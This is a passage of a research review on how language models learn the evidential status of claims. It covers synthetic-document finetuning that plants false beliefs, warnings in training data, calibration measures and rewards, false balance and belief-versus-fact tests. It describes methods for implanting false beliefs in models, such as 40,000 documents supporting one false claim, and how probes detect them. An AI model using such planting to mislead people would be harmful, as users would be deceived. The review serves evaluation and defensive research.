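The amount of repetition also differs. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found a small effect with short definitions, while Slocum and colleagues trained on up to 40,000 documents that all supported one claim. That much repetition could easily outweigh a small difference in trust. Jhang cites a similar effect in prompts, from a study by Schuster and colleagues. Models preferred institutional sources to individuals and social media, but the preference reversed when the less credible source repeated its claim several times.

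Slocum and colleagues also tested whether the credibility of sources matters. They rewrote their documents to cite well-known people and institutions, believable invented ones, or none at all, and found no difference in how well the model learned the claim. Replacing technical language with everyday words lowered belief on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic, so it's hard to tell which change mattered. In the drug example, the result for sources suggests that naming a famous hospital in a press release would have little effect by itself. It might have more effect in a corpus where claims from that hospital usually agreed with the other documents and claims from drug makers usually didn't.

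A developer could test this explanation with a small experiment. They could train a model on 1,000 invented claims with warnings, along with documents without warnings that give the correct version of 500 of them, and then measure the model's belief in the other 500. If warnings fail because nothing in training rewards using them, belief in the other 500 should fall too. If it stays high, a bias towards treating claims as true looks more likely.

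### From finetuning to pretraining

Most of these experiments changed a model that its developer had already finetuned to answer users. Pretraining uses far more text, and the text is far more varied. Five million tokens about one claim would be only 0.00005% of a 10-trillion-token corpus, whereas half of the documents Slocum and colleagues used were about the claim.

One result suggests that pretraining handles fiction better. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, asked models whether various people and things were real. The unmodified Qwen3-14B gave Harry Potter a 1% chance of being real, although its training data presumably contained a lot of text about him with no warning attached. Much of that text would have discussed him as a character in a book, and a single set of planted documents lacks that kind of contrast. Later finetuning may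 also have helped, but the result shows that a model can learn a story in detail and still treat it as fiction.

Synthetic document finetuning damaged this ability. Nutter and colleagues trained models on documents that described an invented habit of an AI model, such as promoting itself. They compared training the finished chat model with training the pretrained version and then adding the change in weights to the chat model:

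| Qwen3-14B | Harry Potter is real | Tyrell Corporation (from *Blade Runner*) is real | Invented things in the documents are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 1% | 3% | 25% |
| Documents trained into the chat model | 55% | 53% | 95% |
| Documents trained into the pretrained version | 25% | 18% | 98% |

The last column averages results from models trained on four different habits. The pretrained version accepted the documents' made-up claims at least as readily, so the basic effect doesn't depend on earlier chat training. But its knowledge of unrelated fiction was damaged less. Some side effects in finetuning experiments may therefore be larger than they would be in pretraining.

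A masked tag before each document also reduced the damage. In models trained the usual way, it lowered the average probability they assigned to unrelated made-up things being real from 59% to 28%. It also weakened the behaviour the documents were meant to teach. The tag contained no warning, so even a meaningless label can help stop the effects of a group of documents from spreading.

Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025), in *FictionalQA*, came somewhat closer to pretraining conditions. They had GPT-4o invent events and write about them as news, social media posts, encyclopedia entries, corporate documents and blogs. They then continued training several pretrained Llama and Gemma models on a mixture of about 5% fiction and 95% web text. The models got better at multiple-choice questions about the events, and larger models improved more. The models learned least from structured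 lists of the same facts, even though they memorised most of the lists. A model could therefore learn more from varied articles about a drug than from a plain list of the trial's results.

Only part of this improvement reflects facts learned from the documents. When the team trained on two-thirds of the events, scores on the remaining third rose almost as much. The models had probably learned something about the kinds of things GPT-4o invents, which helped them guess. Anyone who measures belief after training on synthetic documents should also ask the model about claims left out of training, because otherwise they may mistake good guessing for learning.

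The proportion of fiction also mattered. At 50% or 100%, the models appeared only to memorise the documents word for word. Kirchenbauer and colleagues had far fewer documents about each event than Slocum and colleagues had about each claim, so the two studies aren't directly comparable. Still, a result from a half-synthetic mixture may not hold when the synthetic share is tiny.

*FictionalQA* doesn't test warnings, and its models had already finished pretraining. More pretraining won't necessarily solve the problem. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) showed models from different points in pretraining only obviously true or false examples, then tested them on surprising truths and common misconceptions. Their ability to tell what is true from what sounds true did not improve steadily over pretraining.

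In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, correcting a model afterwards by training it on true statements restored the correct answer to a factual question but did not fix the decisions that depended on it. A model could learn to say that the drug's effect is disputed and still recommend the drug as if it worked.

A more direct test would be to pretrain small models from scratch on text in which invented events make up a very small share. One corpus would contain the invented documents without warnings, a second would add a warning to each, and a third would add both the warnings and separate articles that discuss the events as fiction. If the argument about the loss is right, the warnings alone should change little, and only the third model should learn the stories without treating them as true.

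## Teaching the model to express uncertainty about disputed claims

Suppose a model has learned that the maker claimed the drug halved deaths and that the regulator objected. When a user asks whether the drug halves deaths, the answer should sound only as certain as the evidence allows. Four kinds of answer cover most cases:

| Kind of answer | When it would be right | What the model could say about the drug |
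|---|---|---|
| The claim is established | From March 2026 | "Yes. A large independent trial found in March 2026 that the drug halves deaths." |
| Sources disagree | February 2024 to June 2025 | "The maker says its trial showed that the drug halved deaths, but the regulator objects to the analysis." |
| The evidence is weak | June 2025 to March 2026 | "Nobody knows yet. The journal retracted the only trial because of faulty data." |
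| The model doesn't know | Whenever the model has learned too little about the drug | "I don't know what research there is on this drug." |

A refuted claim needs the same plain wording as an established one, as in "No, the drug doesn't reduce deaths."

The first three answers describe the evidence, while "I don't know" describes only the model. A user told that sources disagree can read both sides, and one told that the evidence is weak may have to wait for a better trial. But if the model lacks the information, a quick search may show that researchers settled the matter long ago.

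A single confidence figure hides these differences, because "I'm 50% sure" could stand for any of the last three answers. A prompt in *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* (2026) has this problem. It asks a language model to score the evidence on a claim from 0 to 1, with 1 for decisive evidence in either direction and intermediate scores for both inconclusive and conflicting evidence. The prompt does include a good warning against judging a conflict only by the ratio of papers on each side, since one strong study can outweigh several weak ones.

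Low confidence can still be a sign of a real dispute. In *Contradiction to Consensus* (2026), models checking claims were generally less confident when evidence from PubMed, Google and Wikipedia led to different verdicts. A user who saw only the lower confidence score couldn't tell that disagreement between the sources was the reason.

A model also has to distinguish between a claim with weak evidence and a claim with an obscure source. *Confident but Conflicted* (2026) has a useful design for testing this. For 12 health claims, it varies who supports the claim, from an anonymous Reddit user to the World Health Organization, separately from the evidence, which ranges from a small pilot study to a multi-site randomized trial.

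### Why hedges in training text are a poor guide

Models learn phrases like "may" and "I'm sure" from people who use them for many reasons. Scientists often hedge by convention. *Hedge detection as a lens on framing in the GMO debates* (2012) quotes the view that an unhedged claim in a research article is probably not new. Press offices have less reason to be careful. A model that copied both habits could hedge the result of a sound independent trial and state the manufacturer's claim as fact.

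Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023), in *Navigating the Grey Area*, counted such phrases in the Pile, a public training corpus. In the Pile's text from the Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites, "I'm sure" and "It must be" appeared 280 times per million words in questions and 104 times in answers. "It could be" and "Maybe it's" appeared 222 times per million words in questions and 436 times in answers. People asking for help wrote, for example, "I'm sure it's a simple error", which admits ignorance, while people who answered often wrote "I think" to be polite.

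Even "100%" expressed complete certainty in only three of the 100 uses that the team sampled. Forty-four of the uses were in negative phrases, and half of those expressed doubt, such as "I'm not 100% sure".

Zhou and colleagues made these counts to explain the surprising results of an earlier experiment. They had added such phrases to trivia questions, as in "What is the capital of France? I think it's...". GPT-3 answered 47% of questions correctly after expressions of uncertainty and 40% after expressions of certainty. Tests of five other models, including GPT-4, mostly showed the same pattern. Naming a source also tended to help. On one set of questions, GPT-3 got 66% right after "Online says it's", compared with 63% with no added phrase. The attribution was false, though, because nobody had looked anything up. The team warned that a model that learned to write such phrases could mislead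 people convincingly.

Those results are now dated, and the phrases were in the prompt rather than in the models' own answers. In *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) studied where models' stated confidence comes from. They used 11 versions of OLMo and Llama models with public training data. Each model answered a question and then gave the probability that it was right. They retrieved ten training texts that resembled the question and answer, and ten that resembled the request for a probability and the model's reply. They estimated each text's influence by comparing its gradient with the gradient for the whole exchange.

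The texts on the subject of the question had more influence in only about 44% of comparisons for OLMo2-13B, compared with about 59% for the smaller OLMo2-7B. The larger model may therefore have been partly imitating how people talk about confidence. But the results hardly changed when Xia and colleagues left the stated probability out of the calculation. They take this as a sign that the method is robust, but it also means the method can't explain why a model said 90% instead of 60%.

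The same doubt applies to more recent models. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026), which tested Sonnet 5 among others, cautions that stated confidence may reflect learned rhetoric. Its tests leave out claims whose truth changes over time, and its check of long answers included only five claims that the evidence contradicted. The results therefore reveal little about how these models would handle claims about the drug.

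### Measuring confidence

A model is *calibrated* if the claims it gives a probability of 60% turn out to be true 60% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. The usual measure is *expected calibration error* (ECE). To calculate it, researchers sort a model's N answers into M groups by stated confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\left|\text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m\right|$$

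Here $n_m$ is the number of answers in group m. The *Brier score* instead compares each stated probability $q_i$ with the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 if the claim proves true and 0 if it doesn't:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(q_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower is better for both. Suppose 60% of a class of disputed claims eventually prove true. A model that always says 95% gets a Brier score of 0.6 × (0.95 − 1)² + 0.4 × (0.95 − 0)², or 0.3625. One that always says 60% does better:

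| Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Always 95% | 0.35 | 0.3625 |
| Always 60% | 0 | 0.24 |
| 90% for half of the claims, of which 90% prove true, and 30% for the rest, of which 30% prove true | 0 | 0.15 |

The second model is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help a user tell a good claim from a bad one. Only the Brier score shows that the third is better. A developer should therefore report both measures.

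A model can be sincere without being well calibrated. *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (2024) calls an answer faithful if its wording is as decisive as the model is confident. A model that has learned the maker's claim from hundreds of copies of a press release might be very confident in it. "The drug halved deaths" would then be a faithful answer, even if the claim were false.

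Both measures require knowing what turned out to be true, which is a problem for claims still in dispute. Some tests avoid this problem by leaving such claims out. *When Expert Disagreement Hurts* (2026), for example, drops questions whose answer is "Maybe" or "Neutral" and keeps 1,989 with a clear yes or no answer. One alternative is to use claims that were once disputed but have since been settled, and to ask the model about them as of a date when they were still disputed. This gives a score for confidence, but someone still has to check separately whether the model described the dispute correctly.

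### What the training methods reward

Researchers have tried several ways to teach models when to be uncertain, and most of them ignore disagreement between sources:

| Method | What the model trains to match | Does it use disagreement between sources? |
|---|---|---|
| Stated probabilities | Its own accuracy on similar questions | No |
| Known and unknown questions | Whether it could already answer each question | No |
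| Linguistic calibration | How often it repeats a claim, then the correct answers to related questions | Only indirectly |
| Penalties for wrong answers | The correct answer, or "I don't know" below a set confidence | No |
| Calibration rewards | The correct answer and its chance of being right | No |

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, finetuned GPT-3 to state its confidence in its answers to arithmetic questions. They measured how often the model got each type of question right, then used that percentage as the correct confidence for every question of that type. This can produce odd labels. For example, if the model usually got two-digit multiplication wrong, it would learn to doubt that 10 × 10 = 100.

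The model was trained only on addition and subtraction. On questions with several right answers, such as naming a prime number below 208, its Brier score was 0.22, better than the 0.34 from giving the same confidence every time. On multiplication and division, it did no better than that baseline (0.155 against 0.153). If 60% of results from companies' own trials held up, a similar method might teach a model to be 60% confident in any such result, but it wouldn't teach the model to mention the regulator.

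A developer can ask a model many questions, check the answers, and finetune it to repeat its correct answers and respond "I don't know" to the questions it got wrong. *UNCLE* (2025) applies this general idea to long answers, which may get some facts right and others wrong, and compares prompting with finetuning. In one of its prompting methods, the prompt includes pairs of answers to the same question, one that sounds certain throughout and one that marks what is uncertain.

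"Known" here usually means that the model's answer matches an answer key. If the key repeats the maker's claim, the model will learn to state that claim confidently. Finetuning a model on information it hasn't learned can also increase hallucinations later, even if it reduces them at first, according to a finding by Gekhman and colleagues that Kalai and colleagues cite.

*Linguistic calibration.* Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, trained Llama 2 7B to put confidence statements in whole paragraphs. They used two stages:

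1. The model wrote many paragraphs on the same topic. Another model summarized them in one paragraph and gave each claim a confidence based on how often it appeared. The team then finetuned Llama on these summaries.
2. Llama wrote new paragraphs, and a separate program read each one and forecast the answer to a related question. Llama's reward was the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the correct answer.

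For example, in a short biography of the racing engineer Rory Byrne, the finished model gave a confidence of 75% that he had been a chief designer in Formula 1. It was better calibrated than versions finetuned only for accuracy, and its accuracy was similar or better. This was also true for questions about biology and medicine, although the model had trained on trivia.

The first stage comes closest to using disagreement between sources. If 70% of the documents say the drug halved deaths and 30% say it made no difference, the model's own paragraphs may split similarly, so it would learn to express about 70% confidence. But forty copies of a press release would affect this figure as much as forty separate sources, and the answer wouldn't mention who disagreed.

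*Penalties for wrong answers.* Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing always pays. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular tests they examined work this way. They propose telling the model a confidence threshold t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A model with a probability p of being right can then expect

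$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

points for answering, which is above zero only if p is greater than t. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer costs three points. (The paper's text says two, but its formula gives three.) If the model is only 60% sure, it can expect to lose 0.6 points by answering, so it does better to say "I don't know".

This proposal is about tests, but the same scores could be used as rewards in training. They would discourage the model from bluffing about the drug, but they wouldn't reward it for answering "The maker and the regulator disagree". A grader looking for yes or no would have to mark that answer as either wrong or "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues themselves call the choice between correct, incorrect and "I don't know" a "false trichotomy".

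To reward calibration as well as correctness, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model give both an answer and a confidence q. The reward was one point for a correct answer and zero for a wrong one, minus the Brier score (the squared error of q). If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, stating 60% confidence earns an average reward of 0.36 (0.6 − 0.24), while stating 95% earns about 0.24 (0.6 − 0.3625). An ordinary reward for correct answers would average 0.6 in both cases, giving the model no incentive to report doubt.

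Some confidence penalties would not work, because a model could get a reward of zero by giving an obviously wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero. With the squared error, an honest attempt always has a higher expected reward than that, unless the model has no chance of being right. With a logarithmic penalty, the honest 60% answer would get an average reward of about −0.07, which is lower than the reward for the deliberately wrong answer.

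Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions with supporting paragraphs, after removing some of the paragraphs needed to answer them. Ordinary reinforcement learning gave 63.0% accuracy and an ECE of 0.37, while the new reward gave 62.1% and 0.03. The improvement carried over only partly to six other sets of questions, where the ECE was 0.46 with ordinary training and 0.21 with the new reward. The model had to notice when evidence was missing, which is useful for the "weak evidence" answer, but the training didn't include sources that contradicted each other.

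*RL-ARC* (2026) keeps the same kind of reward but also accounts for the confidence a model expresses while reasoning. This might detect when a model reasons hesitantly but then states a high confidence figure. The reward still depends on a single correct answer.

### Getting a model to say who disagrees

Instructions alone may not be enough. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, gave models documents that contradicted each other and asked for a three-paragraph report. They split each report into short claims and counted those that at least one document supported and another contradicted. A claim that included suitable qualifications wouldn't normally count. The figures are averages over 100 reports, in percent:

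| Model | No instruction about conflicts | Told to be cautious and hedge | Given detailed rules on hedging and attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 51.3 | 50.4 | 50.2 |
| GPT-5.4-Nano | 52.7 | 51.0 | 51.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 53.9 | 52.0 | 55.8 |

The instructions made little difference, but the measure may score good attribution too low. The detailed rules may have led models to write sentences like "The maker reports that the drug halved deaths, while the regulator reports no effect". Splitting such a sentence can make each half look one-sided, although the whole is fair. The models were also small, and the strongest models may do better.

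On a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, models first answered using search results, then checked their answer against each document for conflicts and answered again. This raised Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's accuracy from 84.9% to 89.0%, compared with 86.8% for a prompt that only asked it to pay attention to the evidence. But one model changed a correct answer about chewing gum in Singapore after several official-looking documents suggested otherwise. Liu and colleagues suggest that training on conflicting evidence may be necessary, though they did not test this.

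A developer could try to teach this using claim records. For each claim, a person or program would write an answer that reflects the state of the evidence on a stated date and names the sources on each side. Before finetuning on these answers, the developer should check that the model has already learned about each dispute, because otherwise the training might teach it to invent disputes. If the model hasn't learned about a dispute, the training answer should be "I don't know".

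None of the studies above tests this directly by labelling a corpus by evidential status, training a model on it and measuring whether the model's confidence fits the evidence. Xia and colleagues come closest to linking a corpus with stated confidence, but they trace a model's existing behaviour without changing the corpus. A developer could train copies of a model with and without the labels, then score their confidence in claims that were once disputed and are now settled. If 60% of those claims proved true, a model that always said 60% would get a Brier score of 0.24, so the labels would be useful only if they brought the score below that.

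### Doubting settled facts

Training a model to hedge can also make it too cautious. If it answers in late 2026 that "some experts believe the drug reduces deaths, while others disagree", it makes an established result sound like a matter of opinion. Journalists call this *false balance*. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) defines it as presenting opposing views as equally credible despite a clear consensus or evidence for one side, and notes that it often comes from a wish to be fair.

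Rewarding a model for the number of hedges it uses would encourage it to hedge established claims too. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) includes a test that looks for contested subjects on which a model states claims without any hedging. The test assumes that a well-calibrated model would hedge at least 67% of the time on such subjects. A model that put "some experts say" before every claim would pass, so a developer also needs to penalize hedges on established claims.

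The balance of opinion in a corpus can also mislead a model. In *Here's Your Evidence*, Efstratiou, Efstratiou and colleagues (2024) compared research papers on COVID-19 with Twitter posts that mentioned them. Posts against the scientific consensus were in the minority, but far more common than the papers justified. A model that copied that balance would make the science seem more disputed than it was.

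Users may also push a model towards false balance by expressing doubt. Cheon (2026), in *Robust for the Wrong Reasons*, tested this on three small, older models, using questions about climate change, vaccines and evolution. In single replies, the models did not generally back down. When users were strongly sceptical about climate change, Llama 3.1 8B used about three times as much language asserting the consensus, but its rebuttals of vaccine myths became slightly weaker. Over five turns of growing scepticism about climate change, it became less firm on plain facts and firmer in correcting myths. Cheon measured the single replies mainly by counting phrases. When a model graded them from 0 to 3, the scores hardly changed, so most of these shifts were probably small.

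Developers can address both overconfidence and false balance in the rules they publish for their models' behaviour. "Present both sides of contested questions" is too vague for this, because it doesn't say what makes a question contested. Under that rule, a model could treat the drug as contested for as long as anyone objected. A more useful rule would cover these cases:

- If a claim is established or refuted, the model says so plainly, even if the user doubts it.
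- If reliable sources disagree, the model names them and gives the date of the dispute. It doesn't write "some experts" unless it can say who they are.
- If nearly all specialists agree, the model gives their view first and mentions a credible minority as a minority. With 95 of 100 heart specialists in favour, it shouldn't give the five dissenters half of the answer.
- If the question is about values, such as whether the drug costs too much, the model states the relevant facts and the main positions without presenting one of them as a fact.

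## Testing what the trained model asserts

A model that calls the drug's effect disputed may still recommend the drug, so a developer needs to test each claim in several ways.

### Four questions for each claim

Suppose the developer tests the model on the evidence as it stood in April 2024, when the regulator had objected and nobody had run a larger trial. The four questions could be:

1. *Is it true?* "Did the drug halve deaths?"
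2. *Who says so?* "Who says that the drug halved deaths?"
3. *Is it disputed?* "Does anyone dispute that the drug halved deaths?"
4. *A task that depends on it.* "A hospital has 1,000 heart patients, and 40 of them die each year. How many lives would it save by giving them all the drug?"

The task doesn't state the claim, so the model has to supply it. A model that treats the claim as true will answer 20.

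| Is it true? | Who says so? | Is it disputed? | Lives saved | What the answers suggest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "That's in dispute" | The maker | Yes, by the regulator | "20 if the maker is right, but the regulator objects" | Knows of the claim without endorsing it |
| "That's in dispute" | The maker | Yes, by the regulator | "20" | Can describe the dispute but still relies on the claim |
| "Yes" | The maker | Yes, by the regulator | "20" | Endorses the claim despite knowing of the dispute |
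| "Yes" | Names nobody | "No" | "20" | Endorses the claim and has lost its source |
| "No" | The maker | Yes, by the regulator | "None" | Rejects the claim, which goes further than the evidence |
| "I don't know" | "I don't know" | "I don't know" | Gives no estimate | Has lost the claim or never learned it |

The first row is the desired result for a disputed claim. A developer who asked only the first question could not tell the first two rows apart. Measuring only how rarely the model endorses the claim would give the last row a perfect score.

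The developer can test whether the model lost a claim or never learned it by asking the same questions of copies saved during training. A multiple-choice question, such as which of four results the maker announced, may also show that the model retains information that it doesn't produce unprompted.

The developer should also ask the second question in reverse before concluding that the model has lost the source. Finetuned models often can't reverse a statement they have learned, so a model trained on "The maker said the drug halved deaths" may correctly answer "What did the maker say about the drug?" but fail to answer "Who says that the drug halved deaths?"

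Each question should start a new conversation, because asking who disputes a claim may make the model's next answer more cautious. Some questions should have "no" as the right answer, such as "Does the regulator say that the drug halved deaths?" Otherwise, a model that always answers "yes" will appear to attribute claims correctly.

### Belief depth

Slocum and colleagues developed a broader set of tests to measure how firmly models held the 24 false claims the researchers had planted. They call this *belief depth* and divide it into three parts: whether the model uses the claim in other contexts, whether it keeps to the claim when challenged, and whether its internal activity for the claim resembles its activity for true claims.

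One planted claim was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. The first two parts of the framework work like this:

| Test | What the model has to do | Usual result after finetuning on synthetic documents |
|---|---|---|
| Downstream task | Write code for a smart oven | Used the planted claim, except for egregious claims |
| Causal implication | Describe safety rules about temperature in a commercial bakery | Often reasoned from the planted claim |
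| Estimate | Estimate a bakery's budget for maintaining its equipment | Often reasoned from the planted claim |
| Instruction to doubt | Answer after reading "You were just finetuned on something false" | Belief fell only slightly |
| Critique | Find what is false in a text that makes the claim | Missed the error unless the claim was very implausible |
| Debate | Defend its answer over four turns against another model | Mostly kept to the claim and often argued back |

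Asking a finetuned model to reason for longer made little difference either. In tests on Qwen3-32B with six claims, the model changed its position while reasoning in at most 10% of cases. Slocum and colleagues suggest that developers may not have trained such models to question their own beliefs.

Indirect questions can detect differences that direct ones miss. When Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 but made them less varied, the models did about as well on direct questions about the claim, yet were much less likely to use it in tasks and estimates. A developer who asked only "Did the drug halve deaths?" could therefore miss that a label had reduced the claim's influence on the model's other answers, or wrongly conclude that it had.

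Different tests can also give conflicting results for the same model. One model had learned that gravity follows an inverse cube law. It used the law to solve physics problems but called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Saying only that the model believes or disbelieves the law would leave out the most useful result, which is that its answer depended on the task.

A model that uses a claim in a task doesn't necessarily endorse it. Slocum and colleagues compared the finetuned models with the original model, which they gave a prompt designed to persuade it of the claim. The prompted model also used the claim, but it often abandoned it when challenged. They also told the original model to pretend that a claim was true, then put it in situations where a wrong answer would cause real harm. On the subtle claims and those about events before the knowledge cutoff, it gave the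 false answer much less often than the finetuned models did. A developer could test the drug claim in a similar way by asking the model for advice about a patient who would have to stop taking a proven treatment.

Testing a model by showing it contrary evidence is less informative. When a simulated web search returned a detailed account of the truth, the finetuned models' belief in the planted claims fell considerably. But the original model shifted about as far towards the false claims when the search results supported them. The test therefore mostly measured how strongly text in the prompt influences models.

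Finally, a developer should check whether the model mentions the claim too often. One planted claim was that the ALS drug Relyvrio had strong trial results and unanimous support from an advisory committee of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Before Slocum and colleagues reduced this side effect, a model trained on the claim could bring up Relyvrio when asked a general question about how the FDA evaluates drugs for rare neurological diseases.

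### What a probe can show

The third part of the framework uses a *linear probe*, a simple program that tries to read from a model's internal activity whether the model is processing a true statement. It calculates

$$p(\text{true}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

where *h* is a list of numbers describing the model's activity at the end of the statement, and *w* and *b* are numbers that the researchers fit using statements they already know to be true or false.

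Slocum and colleagues fitted probes on 200 true and false statements about what category something belongs to, such as whether an airline is a company. They then applied the probes to pairs of statements about each planted claim. A pair counted as evidence of belief only if the probe classified the planted version as true and the real version as false. Finetuning produced this reversal for most claims, but not the most egregious ones.

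The probe also classified the claim as "true" when models were given the persuasive prompt, but those models often dropped the claim under pressure. A "true" classification therefore doesn't show that a model will keep asserting the claim.

In a stricter test, the team used one 8-billion-parameter Llama model with 20 false and 20 true planted facts, plus 20 facts they had not planted. They trained each probe on 59 of the 60 facts and tested it on the remaining one. The probes identified most of the planted falsehoods, but missed all of those about events after the model's knowledge cutoff and three of the five about events before it.

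A probe's success here doesn't prove that the model disbelieves the claim. The synthetic documents used words like "surprising" more often than ordinary web text does, and one probe relied partly on features related to whether something is normal or unusual. That probe may have detected the style of the training documents as well as their falsity. The researchers included the 20 true planted facts to reduce this problem, since they had trained those facts into the model in the same way. When they left those facts out of the probe's training data, it identified more of the false claims, probably because it could also use signs that a fact came from synthetic text.

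Probes can also fail on a new kind of text. When Slocum and colleagues applied their probes to statements in chat format, the probes often classified the false version as true even in the original model. A developer who tested only the finetuned model would have mistaken this error for evidence that the model had learned the false claim.

A probe that sorts statements into true and false can't show whether the model encodes that the maker made a disputed claim or that the regulator objected to it. A developer could train separate probes for "the author asserts this" and "a named source says this", but would still need the four questions to find out whether the model uses that information when it answers.

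### Tests of belief and fact in the prompt

A model can fail a question about who said something because it answers a different question. Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024), in *Belief in the Machine*, introduced a test called KaBLE that shows this clearly. It has 1,000 statements, half true and half false, which the team put into 13 types of question. The main types include:

| Question about a statement X | What the model has to judge |
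|---|---|
| "Is it true that X?" | The claim |
| "I believe that X. Is it true that X?" | The claim, despite the user's belief |
| "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" | The user's belief |
| "Mary believes that X. Does Mary believe that X?" | Someone else's belief |

Other questions use "know" to test whether models understand that nobody can know something false.

In the third type, the right answer is "yes" whether or not X is true, because the user has just said they believe X. The 15 models in the 2024 version answered correctly 92.1% of the time when X was true, but only 54.4% when it was false. They did better when the false belief was someone else's, answering correctly about 80.7% of the time.

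The version published a year later covered 24 models. According to Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), a press release on that version, models released from May 2024 onwards were 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a user's false belief than a true one, and older models were 38.6% less likely. The models tended to correct the user instead. When the belief was someone else's, accuracy was 1.6% lower for false beliefs than for true ones in the newer models and 15.5% lower in the older ones.

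The third-person results are more relevant to the drug because its maker is also a third party. They suggest that newer models can usually distinguish a named source's position from the truth when the statement and the question are in the prompt. KaBLE doesn't test the harder case, where the model must rely on what it remembers from training.

### How much the wording matters

Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase*, extended KaBLE's test of the user's own beliefs to 18 expressions, including "suppose", "was told" and "seriously doubt". They tested ten public models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, on all 1,000 statements with each expression, as in "I suppose that X. Do I suppose that X?"

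The gap for each expression is the accuracy on true claims minus the accuracy on false ones. On average, it was 50 percentage points for "vaguely remember", 49 for "am certain", 28 for "believe" and −14 for "seriously doubt". Testing only "believe" would therefore give a poor idea of how the models handle other wording.

The negative gap suggests that the models may have been checking the claim instead of answering the question about the user's belief. A model that does this will tend to answer "no" when the user seriously doubts something true, which is wrong because the user does doubt it. When the user doubts something false, the model will tend to answer "yes", which happens to be right. A model that simply could not report a user's belief would have no obvious reason to do better on false claims here and worse on them elsewhere.

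The models' written reasoning fits this explanation. In about 43% of 9,000 sampled answers, the reasoning mainly checked whether the claim was true. On false claims, those answers were right 25.1% of the time, compared with 75.8% for the rest. But some prompts may both encourage fact-checking and be harder to answer, so this comparison can't show that fact-checking caused the errors.

Nguyen and Salim therefore changed the instructions. They told the models that they must check the facts, that they could, or that fact-checking wasn't their job. These are the average accuracies on false claims, in percent:

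| Expression | No added instruction | Must check facts | May check facts | Fact-checking forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "believe", "think", "suppose" and "am certain" | 48.3 | 37.2 | 56.8 | 80.7 |
| "vaguely remember" | 33.4 | 25.0 | 39.3 | 62.0 |
| "am 80% confident" | 57.0 | 36.0 | 59.1 | 81.5 |
| "seriously doubt" | 69.1 | 61.2 | 72.0 | 80.6 |

All three instructions mentioned the user's stated belief, so a reminder of the subject can't explain the difference between 37.2% and 80.7%. One sentence shouldn't have helped so much if the models had been unable to report a false belief. Nguyen and Salim call the problem *task confusion*, meaning that the models can do the task but often do a different one. For example, with "believe", Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B went from 33% to 96% on false claims when it was told not to fact-check.

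Confusion may not explain the whole gap. When fact-checking was forbidden, the models were still about 14 points less accurate on false claims than on true ones for the four positive expressions, compared with 38 points before. For "vaguely remember", the gap was 27 points even with fact-checking forbidden.

The right answer was also "yes" every time. Nguyen and Salim still found the effect when they moved "yes" to different positions in the list of options, so a preference for the first option can't explain it. But the instruction may have made models more willing to say "yes" in general. Testing this would require questions whose right answer is "no", such as "I believe that X. Do I doubt that X?"

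Another experiment reduced the models' attention to the claim while they wrote their answers. In Llama 3.1 8B, this raised accuracy on users' false beliefs from 59% to 71%. Its accuracy when asked whether the same false claims were true fell only from 83% to 80%, so the model hadn't simply started saying "yes" to everything. Of the other nine models, none improved by more than about a point, and one got worse.

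The study covered only public models and single questions, so commercial models or longer conversations might give different results. But it suggests a precaution for the four-question test. If a model answers "Does the maker say that the drug halved deaths?" with "No, the drug has no proven effect", it may have judged whether the claim is true rather than forgotten who made it. The developer should repeat the question with a sentence such as "This question is about what the maker says, not about whether it is true." If the answer improves, the model had learned the attribution. The original wording still matters, because users won't add that sentence.

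### Controls

Suppose a developer trains a model on labelled documents, and it endorses the maker's claim in 10% of answers. That figure means little without something to compare it with:

| Control | What it shows |
|---|---|
| The original model, before training | How often it would endorse the claim by guessing |
| A copy trained on the same documents without labels | How much of the result comes from the labels |
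| The original model with the labelled documents in its prompt | Whether it can understand the labels when it sees them |
| Questions about unrelated true facts | Whether the labels made it doubt everything |
| The trained model after further training on ordinary text | Whether its caution lasts |

The original model can score high even before training on the planted claims. For their claims about recent events, Slocum and colleagues took surprising news, such as the fall of the Assad regime in Syria, and planted the opposite. The false version often seemed more likely, so models already favoured it before that training. A developer who invents drug trials has the same problem if most of the invented results are what a reader would expect.

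The copy trained without labels is the most important comparison for judging the labels. If it endorses the claim in 70% of answers, the labels probably worked, but if it does so in only 12%, they had little effect, and the documents may not have taught either model much. Both copies need the same documents, number of training steps and learning rate. Any extra text at the start of a document may have an effect, so a third copy trained with a meaningless label of the same length would make the comparison fairer.

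Putting the documents in the prompt shows whether a model fails to understand a label or fails to learn from it in training. The models that learned false claims despite warnings understood the warnings but did not learn from them.

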